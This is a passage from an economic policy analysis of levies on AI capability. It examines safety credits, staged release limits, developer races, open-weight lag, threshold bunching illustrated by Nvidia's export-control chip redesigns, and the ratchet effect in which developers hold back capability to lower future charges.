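In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms choose when to adopt the technology, but its quality grows at the same rate whatever the tax. The model can therefore be used to justify a charge that rises with quality, but not to estimate how much capability developers would give up in response. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely firms use the technology. They note that the case for experimenting in a few sectors would be stronger if early use taught people how to avoid misuse.

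They also find that taxing every sector at the same rate often fails, because it delays adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. For example, a social media platform may profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great damage to democracy. Its own losses are small, so it adopts early under any uniform tax. They propose a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors can use the technology freely and high-damage sectors have to wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this is always better than no regulation when firms bear only part of the damage, and that combining it with a tax is better still.

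### Safeguards and safety credits

A levy on capability gives the developer no reason to make a model of a given capability *k* safer. A uniform tax has the same flaw, as does the nuclear fee that Trout criticises.

Suppose the developer could add safeguards that cost 40 a year and cut the harm from 20 per unit to 5. Under the levy of 20 per unit it won't, because the safeguards would save it nothing. It builds to *k* = 8 without them, and society gets 320 as before. With the safeguards and *k* = 9.5, society would get about 411 after paying for them.

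A credit can fix this. If the government takes 15 per unit off the levy for a developer with working safeguards, the developer owes only 5 per unit. It then has two options:

- Without safeguards, it pays 20 per unit, builds to *k* = 8 and keeps 320.
- With safeguards, it pays 5 per unit, builds to *k* = 9.5 and keeps about 411 after paying for them.

The developer chooses the safeguards, and the public gets a more capable model that does 47.5 in total harm instead of 160. The levy has become a charge on harm. The credit can be useful without being exactly right. A credit of 4 per unit would be too small to cover the cost of the safeguards, but 5 would be just enough.

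The tax credits that Eyal and Arbel propose for safety work could operate this way, but much depends on what earns the credit. A credit for every dollar spent on safety gives a developer a reason to spend more and to label other work as safety, but not to choose the work that prevents the most harm. A credit for reducing harm is better in principle, but it requires the regulator to know how well the safeguards work.

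### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

The developer's own view of the risk affects what it builds if the government charges for harm after it happens. Suppose the regulator expects 20 of harm per unit and the developer expects 5. If the developer must pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects to pay 5 per unit and builds to *k* = 9.5. A levy of 20 per unit, charged in advance, leads it to build to *k* = 8 whatever it believes.

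An advance levy is therefore enough to deal with disagreement when the developer chooses only *k*. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why it is not enough when the developer also decides how widely to release a model whose dangers are unknown. In their model, a single developer has a finished algorithm and two periods in which to sell it. In the first period, it can release the algorithm to everyone or to a limited group as a beta test, which may reveal how much harm the algorithm does. In the second, it releases the algorithm widely or withdraws it.

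The developer is more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society, and the regulator doesn't know how much more. If everyone agreed about the risk, a tax equal to the actual harm would lead the developer to test and release exactly as society would want. An optimistic developer expects a small tax bill, so it releases too widely. Even when everyone agrees, the tax also fails if the harm could exceed what the developer can pay.

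A tax charged in advance and based on the regulator's own estimate of harm has two problems. First, the developer suffers some of the harm itself, so one that expects little harm has less reason of its own to hold back. Second, an optimistic developer overestimates the chance that the test will clear its algorithm, so it values the test too highly and tests the algorithm on too many people. The regulator could correct both errors if it knew the developer's beliefs. But if it asked, developers would exaggerate their worries to lower their tax. A single rate per user can only suit the average developer.

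Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy in two stages instead:

1. If the uncertainty about harm is low, the regulator allows full release. If it is high, the regulator sets a maximum number of users for a beta test.
2. The regulator looks at what the test revealed, and either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

The limit works without any knowledge of the developer's beliefs, because even the most pessimistic developer in the model would want more users than the limit allows. Every developer therefore ends up at the limit. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of limited release. In that project, which began in April 2026, Anthropic itself chose to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks.

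Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its result depends on several assumptions. They judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that was too pessimistic would hold back useful models and the theory would count this as a success. They also compare their policy with a tax at a constant rate per user. A more complicated tax that took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would do equally well, although it would in effect be a limit. They expect taxes on actual harm to work well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and the government can make developers pay.

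As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody chooses how capable to make the technology, so the result is not a reason to reject a levy on capability. It suggests that such a levy needs a separate rule for release, because a regulator cannot tell from any rate per unit of *k* whether a particular model is safe enough for everyone to use.

### Races between developers

Competition gives a developer another reason to build a more capable model, because a better model takes customers from its rivals. Suppose two developers like the one in the example compete, and each unit of capability also wins 40 of business from the other. Each unit is now worth 140 to the developer that builds it, so both build to *k* = 14. The business they win from each other cancels out, so each makes 1,400 − 980 = 420, when both could have made 500 by stopping at 10.

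Neither company can stop alone without losing customers to the other. A levy of 40 per unit on both cancels the value of taking business from a rival and returns them to *k* = 10. This is a gain for the two companies together even if their models harm no one else. If the models are harmful, the rate should be higher.

The companies would still object, since each would owe 400 and keep only 100. The government could greatly reduce this bill by charging 40 per unit only above *k* = 8. The marginal rate above 8 stays the same, so both companies still build to 10, but each owes just 80 and keeps 420, the same as in the race.

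A levy on only one developer has a very different effect. The taxed developer goes down to *k* = 10 and the other stays at 14. This four-unit gap moves 160 of business to the untaxed developer, which now makes 580. The taxed developer makes 340 before the levy. If it owes 40 on every unit, it pays 400 and loses 60. It would then have to close, move or persuade the government to change the levy.

In a real race, developers also choose how much to spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes this choice in a model where developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer with better performance is more likely to win a fixed prize. Spending on safety reduces the chance of a disaster, which would destroy the prize and harm everyone.

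Jensen and colleagues find that a tax on compute, which raises its price, can make the race between developers either safer or more dangerous. Developers respond to higher prices by buying less compute for performance, which makes safety easier to achieve, but they also buy less compute for safety. When developers are identical, the price increase reduces the risk of disaster only if θ > α/β. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

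Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, and developers halve what they spend on each. The odds of avoiding a disaster then rise by 41% if θ = 2 and fall by 16% if θ = 0.5. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Jensen and colleagues mention one experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, and treat it as a sign that cheaper compute could sometimes increase safety. That is weak evidence for deciding whether to tax or subsidise compute.

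A levy on capability itself might do better than one on compute, because it wouldn't make compute for safety work more expensive. However, Jensen and colleagues do not model such a levy. They solved their model by computer and checked each claim at a selection of values, so the claims held in those tests but are not proven. They also assume that the number of developers is fixed and that the prize is the same however good the winning AI model is.

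They also study what happens when compute is cheaper for one developer than for the others. A large enough discount makes the race safe, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety, but a small discount can increase the danger. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, helping the weaker developer catch up is especially risky, because closely matched rivals both put less effort into safety. A levy on only the leading developers could have the same effect by helping untaxed rivals catch up.

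### Developers that the levy doesn't reach

The strongest practical objection to a levy in a single country is that AI development could simply move abroad, where Michel expects it would continue. Faivre and Cen note that even a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction or run their computing offshore. Open-weight developers are especially hard to tax because they publish their models' trained parameters, which anyone can download and run.

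How much this matters depends on how far behind the untaxed developers are. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a levy delayed closed developers by more than four months and open-weight developers carried on as before, the world's most capable model could be untaxed.

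The four-month estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model, but warns that the index relies on simple test conditions that differ from the coding tools developers train their models to use. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap may be almost twice as large as public tests show. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that the lag is six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

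The most practical reply to the objection is to charge developers where they sell a model, not where they train it. A company that moved its data centres abroad would still owe the levy on a model it offered at home, just as New York's charge applies to any large developer that operates a frontier model in the state. This does little about open-weight models, which may have no seller. Casar's bill would tax the company that deploys one, but someone running a model privately for a harmful purpose is unlikely to pay the tax.

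Another reply is that a levy on some developers may still reduce harm. In the race example, taxing one developer lowers the total capability of the two models from 28 to 24. If harm adds up across models, as it might with fraud or disinformation, this is a partial success. But if the main danger comes from the most capable model available, the levy does not reduce it, because that model is still at *k* = 14. The race example assumes that the untaxed developer's plans do not depend on what the taxed one does. If open-weight developers learn from the leaders' models and methods, slowing the leaders would also slow the open-weight developers, and the gap would close less than the objection suggests.

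The lag between closed and open-weight models gives cyber defenders time to prepare, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Those with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A levy that delays only closed models would shorten this time. If open-weight models are six months behind and the levy delays closed ones by two, defenders have four months left. Covering open-weight developers as well would avoid this, and AISI's other finding makes their inclusion more important, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

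## What do developers do near a threshold?

A levy that rises smoothly with capability makes every developer build a slightly less capable model. A threshold has no effect on some developers but makes others reduce capability a lot, especially those that would otherwise have built a model just beyond it.

### A notch and a kink

Suppose the government charges a fee of 100 to any developer whose model reaches *k* = 9. The developer from the running example makes 500 at *k* = 10 and keeps 400 after the fee. Just below 9 it makes about 495 and owes nothing, so it stops there, giving up about 5 in profit to avoid the fee. A fee of 6 would have been enough to stop it, because a developer loses very little profit by moving a short way from its best choice.

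Other developers may have more to lose. Suppose they all have costs of 5*k*² but earn different amounts per unit of capability. One that earns 130 per unit would build to *k* = 13 without a levy, and one that earns 140 would build to 14. If *b* is the capability a developer would choose without a levy, it earns 10*b* per unit, and its profit at any *k* is

10*b* × *k* − 5*k*² = 5*b*² − 5(*b* − *k*)²

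The term 5*b*² is the most the developer can make, and 5(*b* − *k*)² is what it loses by building to *k* instead of *b*. A developer with *b* above the threshold *T* therefore stops just below *T* if

5(*b* − *T*)² < fee

With a threshold of 9 and a fee of 100, every developer with *b* between 9 and about 13.5 stops just below the threshold, so nobody builds a model between those two values. The developer with *b* = 13 would keep 745 if it built to 13 and paid the fee, but it makes 765 just below the threshold. The developer with *b* = 14 would make only 855 below the threshold, so it builds to 14, pays the fee and keeps 880.

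The width of this gap grows with the square root of the fee. A fee of 400 would double it. A fee of 1, a hundredth of the original, would still leave a gap a tenth as wide, so even a small notch can cause visible bunching.

A kink arises if the government instead charges 20 for each unit above 9. Developers with *b* above 11 then build two fewer units than they would with no levy, as they did under the smooth levy. Those with *b* between 9 and 11 stop at 9, because they have no reason to go lower.

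| Choice without a levy | Notch: fee of 100 at *k* = 9 | Kink: 20 per unit above 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Builds to 8, pays 0 | Builds to 8, pays 0 |
| 10 | Stops just below 9, pays 0 | Builds to 9, pays 0 |
| 13 | Stops just below 9, pays 0 | Builds to 11, pays 40 |
| 14 | Builds to 14, pays 100 | Builds to 12, pays 60 |

If each unit of capability causes 20 of harm, every developer should reduce capability by two units. Under the notch, the developer with *b* = 13 cuts back by four units and the developer with *b* = 14 doesn't cut back at all, although its model is more dangerous. The notch makes more sense if harm jumps at the threshold. Suppose any model at or above *k* = 9 could help someone build a weapon, and this adds 100 of expected harm. A fee of 100 then stops exactly those developers that would gain less than 100 by crossing the threshold.

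The example assumes that developers can choose *k* precisely. In practice, a developer can plan how much compute to use before training begins but can't be sure how capable the model will be. We should therefore expect tighter bunching below a compute threshold than below a test-score threshold. New York's notch is probably small compared with the cost of a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Restraint and avoidance

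Bunching just below a threshold can mean that developers have built weaker models, split their work into parts that each fall below the threshold, or put more effort into something the threshold doesn't count. A regulator that sees only the counted quantity can't tell which of these has happened.

Splitting is easiest when the law treats each company or training run separately. A developer with $800 million in revenue could divide into two companies with $400 million each, both below a $500 million threshold. New York's rules on affiliates and later training prevent both kinds of splitting. A rule would be harder to write for a model that one company trains and an unrelated company then improves.

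A developer facing a compute threshold can also choose its training data more carefully, train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or let the finished model compute more before it answers. If it trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below New York's threshold, and spends the savings on these methods, the model might be as capable as one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Faivre and Cen warn that a badly designed tax can leave loopholes that lead firms to do something more harmful than what it taxes.

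In banking, splitting is known as smurfing. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers began to break large deposits into smaller ones. Congress outlawed the practice in 1986. Banks also have their own secret alert thresholds. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025) tested whether criminals had learned those of a large Danish bank. They estimated how transactions would be distributed if nobody reacted to the thresholds, then looked for too many transactions just below them and too few above. They found no sign of smurfing, although their simulations suggest that the method can detect it when it affects as few as 0.1% to 0.5% of transactions.

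Secrecy is less useful for a levy, because a developer has to know when it owes money. The statistical test would also be hard to apply to AI models, because very few come close to 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas the simulations used 50,000 and 250,000 transactions. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have run out of money, chips or data. Internal documents, or a late change of plan that made sense only because of the threshold, would be better evidence of deliberate avoidance.

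### Evidence from taxpayers, cars and French firms

Economists have measured bunching around thresholds in settings with many more observations than there are for AI. These settings are only analogies for AI, but they show how strongly people and firms can react to a threshold.

Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied income tax records from Pakistan, where moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, not just the part above the cutoff. For example, if the rate goes from 5% to 7.5% at an income of 300,000 rupees, earning one more rupee adds 7,500 rupees in tax. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp clusters of taxpayers just below the cutoffs.

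But many people reported incomes slightly above a cutoff, where they would have had more money after tax if they had earned less. Most taxpayers in these ranges did not react to the incentive, perhaps because they didn't know about it or couldn't easily change their income. The largest AI developers employ lawyers and plan their training runs months ahead, so they are less likely to cross a threshold by accident.

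*Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) examines fuel economy policies, including the US Gas Guzzler Tax. The tax is zero for cars rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more, $1,000 for cars rated just below that, and rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Sallee and Slemrod found more ratings just on the favourable side of such cutoffs than chance would explain, because automakers had adjusted the ratings precisely enough to qualify.

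An automaker can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon through small changes, such as tyres with less rolling resistance. These save fuel, but the tax gives the automaker no reason to go further until the next step comes within reach. It also encourages the automaker to improve the cars closest to a cutoff, which may not be the cheapest to improve. AI developers would probably respond the same way if they paid less for passing a safety test at a fixed score.

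Many French labour regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) combined data on French firms with their patents and found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below this threshold. When demand for their products grows, firms just below the threshold also increase their innovation less than other firms do. A successful invention would make them grow and so subject them to the extra regulations.

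Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the data and estimated that the regulations reduce innovation across the economy by more than 5%, about as much as a 2.5% tax on profits would. The loss came mostly from small improvements, because a firm that expects a breakthrough to take it far beyond 50 employees has little reason to stay below. Such a firm resembles the developer with *b* = 14, which pays the fee and builds what it wanted to. The 5% figure depends on the model, unlike the dip below 50 employees, which is visible in the data.

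A threshold based on a company's size can affect its research even when the regulations don't mention innovation, as in France. AI developers with revenue near $500 million might therefore limit their research too. However, most developers of the most capable models earn far more than that.

### Chips designed to fall below a limit

The closest case in the AI industry is the US control on chip exports. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more.

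The performance measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 GB/s, so it needed a licence.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. It also made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. Chips needed a licence only if they reached the limits for both processing performance and connection speed, so Nvidia only had to reduce the connection speed.

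In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on data exchange from the rule, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also added lower limits for chips that fit a lot of processing into a small area, including one that started at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below that limit.

The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it could read its memory faster, and the rule did not count memory speed. Memory speed matters because a chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too.

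To stay under the government's limits, Nvidia's designers reduced what the government measured and kept or improved what it didn't. Each time the government changed the limits, Nvidia lost a product and designed another.

The limits still stopped Chinese customers from buying Nvidia's best chips, but Nvidia kept developing more powerful ones for everyone else. Similarly, an AI developer might respond to a levy in one country by offering a weaker model there, which would reduce capability in that country without slowing development elsewhere. The developer could not avoid the levy this way if it applied to its most capable model, wherever that model was sold. Nvidia also could not pay to exceed the limits, as a developer could under a levy, so its reaction doesn't show how large a levy would need to be to have the same effect.

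### Charges tied to chip performance

The US government later began to sell permission to exceed the limits. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, including sales of the H20. On December 8, according to JD Supra (2026), President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for 25%. The H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, therefore faced a higher rate, but the two rates came from separate deals, not from a schedule that other chips would follow.

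The 25% charge took the form of an import tariff, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) contains the official text, which took effect on January 15, 2026. Importers owe 25% of a chip's value if its performance falls inside one of two bands:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
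|---|---|---|
| First band | More than 14,000 and less than 17,500 | More than 4,500 and less than 5,000 GB/s |
| Second band | More than 20,800 and less than 21,100 | More than 5,800 and less than 6,200 GB/s |

The H200 falls in the first band and the MI325X in the second. Chips for US data centres, research, start-ups and several other US uses are exempt. The tariff does apply to chips that enter the US on their way to China, and importers cannot reclaim it when they re-export the chips.

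The tariff depends on performance but does not rise with it. It does not apply to a chip with a TPP of 18,000, which falls between the two bands, or to a chip far more powerful than those in either band. Suppose an H200 is worth $20,000 at the border, so the tariff is $5,000. If Nvidia reduced the chip's memory bandwidth by about 6%, from about 4,800 GB/s to 4,500, it would fall outside the band and the tariff would no longer apply.

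This would be a repeat of the A800, but the export rule published on the same day makes it difficult. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Before that, they would normally have refused. The rule also sets several conditions that limit redesigns:

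- The chip must have been on sale in the US when BIS published the rule.
- The applicant must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the US.
- An independent laboratory in the US must test a sample from every shipment before export.

The 50% limit may be the most effective of these against chips designed only for China. If Nvidia sold no such chips in the US, it could send none to China. AI regulators could similarly require a developer to offer the same model in places with and without a levy. The laboratory test is easier for chips than it would be for AI models, because a chip's peak performance is a published specification that a laboratory can check, while a model's test score depends partly on how testers elicit its capabilities.

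Sales figures are weak evidence of the charge's effect, because China restricted the same chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries arrived only in August 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter ending October 25. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

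### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies also found a way around the limits without any new chip. They could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in data centres in other countries. The 2023 rule banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

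BIS closed this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

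A company could try to stay below this threshold by renting 700 chips from each of three data centres. The rule therefore adds together the chips in linked data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A company that trained one large model on all 2,100 chips would have to link the sites, which would put it far above the threshold, but it might stay below if it used them for unrelated, smaller jobs. A compute threshold for AI models could work the same way, by adding up all the training that contributes to one model, whichever company or data centre does it.

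Such a rule requires knowing who is using the chips, so suppliers are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so a data centre needs permission if it later starts to provide the restricted access.

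BIS maintains that the 2023 rule has always banned these rentals. Companies have less reason to look for loopholes if they expect a regulator to treat using them as a violation years later. But this approach also penalises companies that read an unclear rule in good faith, and the US took three years to write a clear one.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

A threshold can also change the behaviour of companies it doesn't apply to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a model of two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator sets a safety minimum instead of a charge.

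The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how safe to make the model, or gives up.
4. The specialist decides how much safer to make it, or gives up. If either company gives up, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, so each keeps 0.1875.

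Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach at least 0.49. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The generalist knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 even without its help, so it spends nothing on safety and keeps 0.245. The specialist reaches 0.49 alone, spending 0.2401 and keeping 0.0049. That is still better than giving up, so it continues.

A lower minimum can reduce safety more. With an equal split, the generalist prefers to do nothing whenever the minimum is above 0.375, because half of 0.375 is what it kept without regulation. A minimum of 0.38 therefore reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist continues as it did without regulation, and a minimum of 0.5 or above can't reduce safety.

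Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that if both companies receive some of the revenue and costs rise with the square of the improvement, some minimum safety level for the specialist alone will make the product less safe. This happens when the minimum is below the level of safety the companies would have reached without it, and the generalist earns more by doing only what is needed to keep the specialist in business than by continuing as before. The range of minimums that reduce safety is wider when the generalist receives a larger share of the revenue.

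Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company keeps 0.25, which is more than it would keep without regulation. The companies could not rely on a private promise to reach these levels, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by doing less than it promised. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

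The proof covers a product whose only quality is safety. When Laufer and colleagues added performance, they solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer and again found that weak rules for the specialist could backfire. Both the proof and the computed games assume that customers pay more for a safer product and that companies always meet the required minimum. If customers did not pay for safety, the generalist would have no reason to invest in it without regulation, so a weak rule would have no investment to reduce. The paper has no data on real developers.

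The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a levy on capability. A specialist that pays for each unit of capability has no duty to reach a particular level of safety, so the generalist can't count on it to do the safety work. A tax credit for safety is a closer parallel. Suppose a hospital software company earns the credit once its product reaches a fixed level of safety, and the credit is large enough that the company will do whatever that takes. The company that built the underlying model could then leave more of the safety work to the software company. The government could reduce this risk by making part of the credit depend on how safe the underlying model was before the software company adapted it.

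## Why hold back if this year's result sets next year's charge?

So far, the developer in the example has known its terms in advance. In practice, a regulator that sees a strong result may conclude that the developer can afford to pay more, and raise its charge the next year. A developer that expects this has a reason to do less than its best now. This is called the ratchet effect. No AI developer has yet faced a charge that depends on its own past results, so the case for expecting the effect in AI rests on economic models and analogies with factories, offices and laboratory experiments.

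### Soviet factory targets

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target and paid its manager a bonus for exceeding it. They knew less than the manager about what the factory could produce, so they used last year's output as a guide to this year's target. A manager who did very well one year therefore faced a harder target the next. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces discussion of the problem to studies of Soviet planning from the 1950s.

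Weitzman (1980), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, analysed a manager who knows the rule by which planners revise the target. Suppose the manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit above the target, and the planners then raise the target by a fraction λ of the surplus. With λ = 0.5, a factory that beats its target by 10 gets a target 5 higher the next year. Now suppose the manager produces one extra unit this year and leaves later output unchanged:

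1. This year, the extra unit earns *b*.
2. Next year, the target is λ higher, so the manager loses *b*λ.
3. Next year's surplus is also λ smaller, so the target then rises by less. In the third year it is only λ(1 − λ) higher than it would have been, and the manager loses *b*λ(1 − λ).
4. Each later loss is 1 − λ times the one before.

These losses add up to exactly *b*. The manager eventually gives back the whole bonus, and gains only by having the money sooner. At an interest rate of *r*, the losses are worth *b*λ/(*r* + λ) today, so the extra unit is worth

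*b* − *b*λ/(*r* + λ) = *b* × *r*/(*r* + λ)

With *r* = 0.10 and λ = 0.5, this is a sixth of *b*. A bonus of 60 roubles a unit motivates the manager only as much as 10 roubles would if the target never moved. The calculation assumes the manager stays in the job, since a manager who leaves next year avoids most of the losses.

More frequent revisions weaken the incentive further. If the planners move the target by half the surplus every quarter instead of every year, the interest rate per quarter is about 2.5%, and the extra unit is worth about a twentieth of *b*.

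The same arithmetic can weaken a levy. Suppose a developer owes 20 for each unit of *k* above a threshold, and the regulator raises the threshold each year by half the amount by which the developer exceeded it, so that the levy keeps applying only to advanced models. An extra unit costs the developer 20 this year but raises its threshold in later years. The levy then has the same effect as one of about 3.3 per unit, and the developer builds to about 9.7 instead of 8. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities rises with the most advanced models in a similar way, although it triggers duties, not a levy. Whether a developer holds back therefore depends on whether good results make its later terms harsher or milder.

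The Soviet government later tried a bonus scheme in which each manager proposed a target and earned the most by naming the amount the factory would actually make. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) report that managers could still gain by producing less than they otherwise would, because this year's output continued to inform next year's terms. An AI regulator that rewarded developers for accurately forecasting their own test scores would have the same problem, because a developer could forecast a modest score and meet it by building a modest model.

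### An able developer that stops early

The running example can show when holding back is profitable. The able developer earns 100*k* and spends 5*k*², so its profit peaks at *k* = 10, where it makes 500. A weaker developer, with costs of about 8.33*k*², does best at *k* = 6, where it makes 300. The regulator charges nothing in year one. In year two, it charges each developer half of the yearly profit that it infers from the year-one model. The regulator sees *k* but not costs, so it assumes that any developer at *k* = 6 is a weak one.

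| Able developer's choice in year one | Profit in year one | Fee in year two | Profit in year two after the fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds to 10 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| Stops at 6 | 420 | 150 | 350 | 770 |

In year two, the fee no longer depends on what the developer does, so it builds to 10 either way. Stopping at 6 in year one costs it 80 and saves it 100 a year later. Holding back therefore pays if next year's money is worth more than 80% of this year's, which is true at any interest rate below 25%. (It would do even better by building to 10 and convincing the regulator that it had stopped at 6.)

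The incentive to hold back also depends on the size of the fee. If the regulator took only 30% of inferred profit, stopping at 6 would save 60 and cost 80, so the able developer would show its full capability. Even with no discounting, imitating such a weak developer is worthwhile only if the fee exceeds 40%.

A developer may hold back for longer when there are more years of fees ahead. Suppose that over three years, the regulator sets each year's fee by the best result it has seen so far. Building to 10 from the start earns the developer 1,000 in total. Stopping at 6 for one year earns 1,020, and stopping there for two years earns 1,040. In that last case, the regulator doesn't learn what the developer can do until the final year, when it can no longer use the information.

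If capability causes harm, the public benefits from this restraint. If each unit of capability causes 20 of harm a year, stopping at 6 instead of 10 avoids 80 a year, exactly what it costs the developer. But the eventual jump from 6 to 10 comes without warning, after the regulator has planned its staff and safeguards for a developer that could only reach 6.

### A regulator that expects the trick

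A regulator that understands the incentive to hold back won't assume that every developer that stops at 6 is weak. Suppose half of all developers are able. If every able developer stopped at 6 in year one of the two-year example, the regulator would expect an average profit of 400 from developers at that level and charge each of them 200. Holding back would then save only 50, so able developers would stop doing it. But once they all built to 10, the regulator could again infer that a developer at 6 was weak, the fee at that level would fall back to 150, and holding back would be worthwhile again.

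In equilibrium, a quarter of the able developers hold back. One in five developers at *k* = 6 is then able, so the regulator expects an average profit of 340 and charges 170. Holding back then saves an able developer 80, which is exactly what it costs. The weak developers pay 20 more than they would if no able developers imitated them, although they have hidden nothing.

The outcome depends on how common able developers are. If only one in ten is able, the able ones can all stop at 6, because the regulator's estimate rises only to 320 and its fee to 160, and holding back still saves 90.

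Freixas and colleagues found the same three outcomes in a model of a planner and a factory with either high or low productivity. The high-productivity factory always, sometimes or never imitates the low-productivity one, depending on how the cost of hiding its productivity compares with the discounted gain. For any bonus the planner sets in year one, exactly one of these outcomes occurs.

Their planner can respond by making hiding more expensive. When a higher bonus does this, as in their standard example, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as it would be without a second year. A first-year levy makes hiding less expensive. If the able developer in the example already owes 20 for each unit, its best choice is *k* = 8, which earns it 320, and the weak developer builds only to 4.8. Imitating the weak developer then costs the able one about 51 instead of 80. If the inferred profit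 and later fee are unchanged, the levy makes holding back more attractive.

They also find that the planner may do best to set terms under which the less productive factory doesn't operate in the first year, even if the planner would want both factories to operate in a single-year relationship. An able factory that wanted to pass for a weak one would then have to shut down, which costs more than producing a little less. An AI regulator could use a high entry fee in the same way, but the fee would keep out weaker developers' models and reduce competition.

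### Rewards that attract the wrong developer

When there are developers at every level of ability, an able one doesn't have to hold back far. Suppose the regulator still charges half of inferred profit and takes each result at face value. The developer that could reach 10 does best by stopping at 7.5, which loses it about 31 in year one and saves it about 63 in year two. Even a small fee causes some holding back, as a small notch does. With a fee of 10%, the same developer would stop at 9.5.

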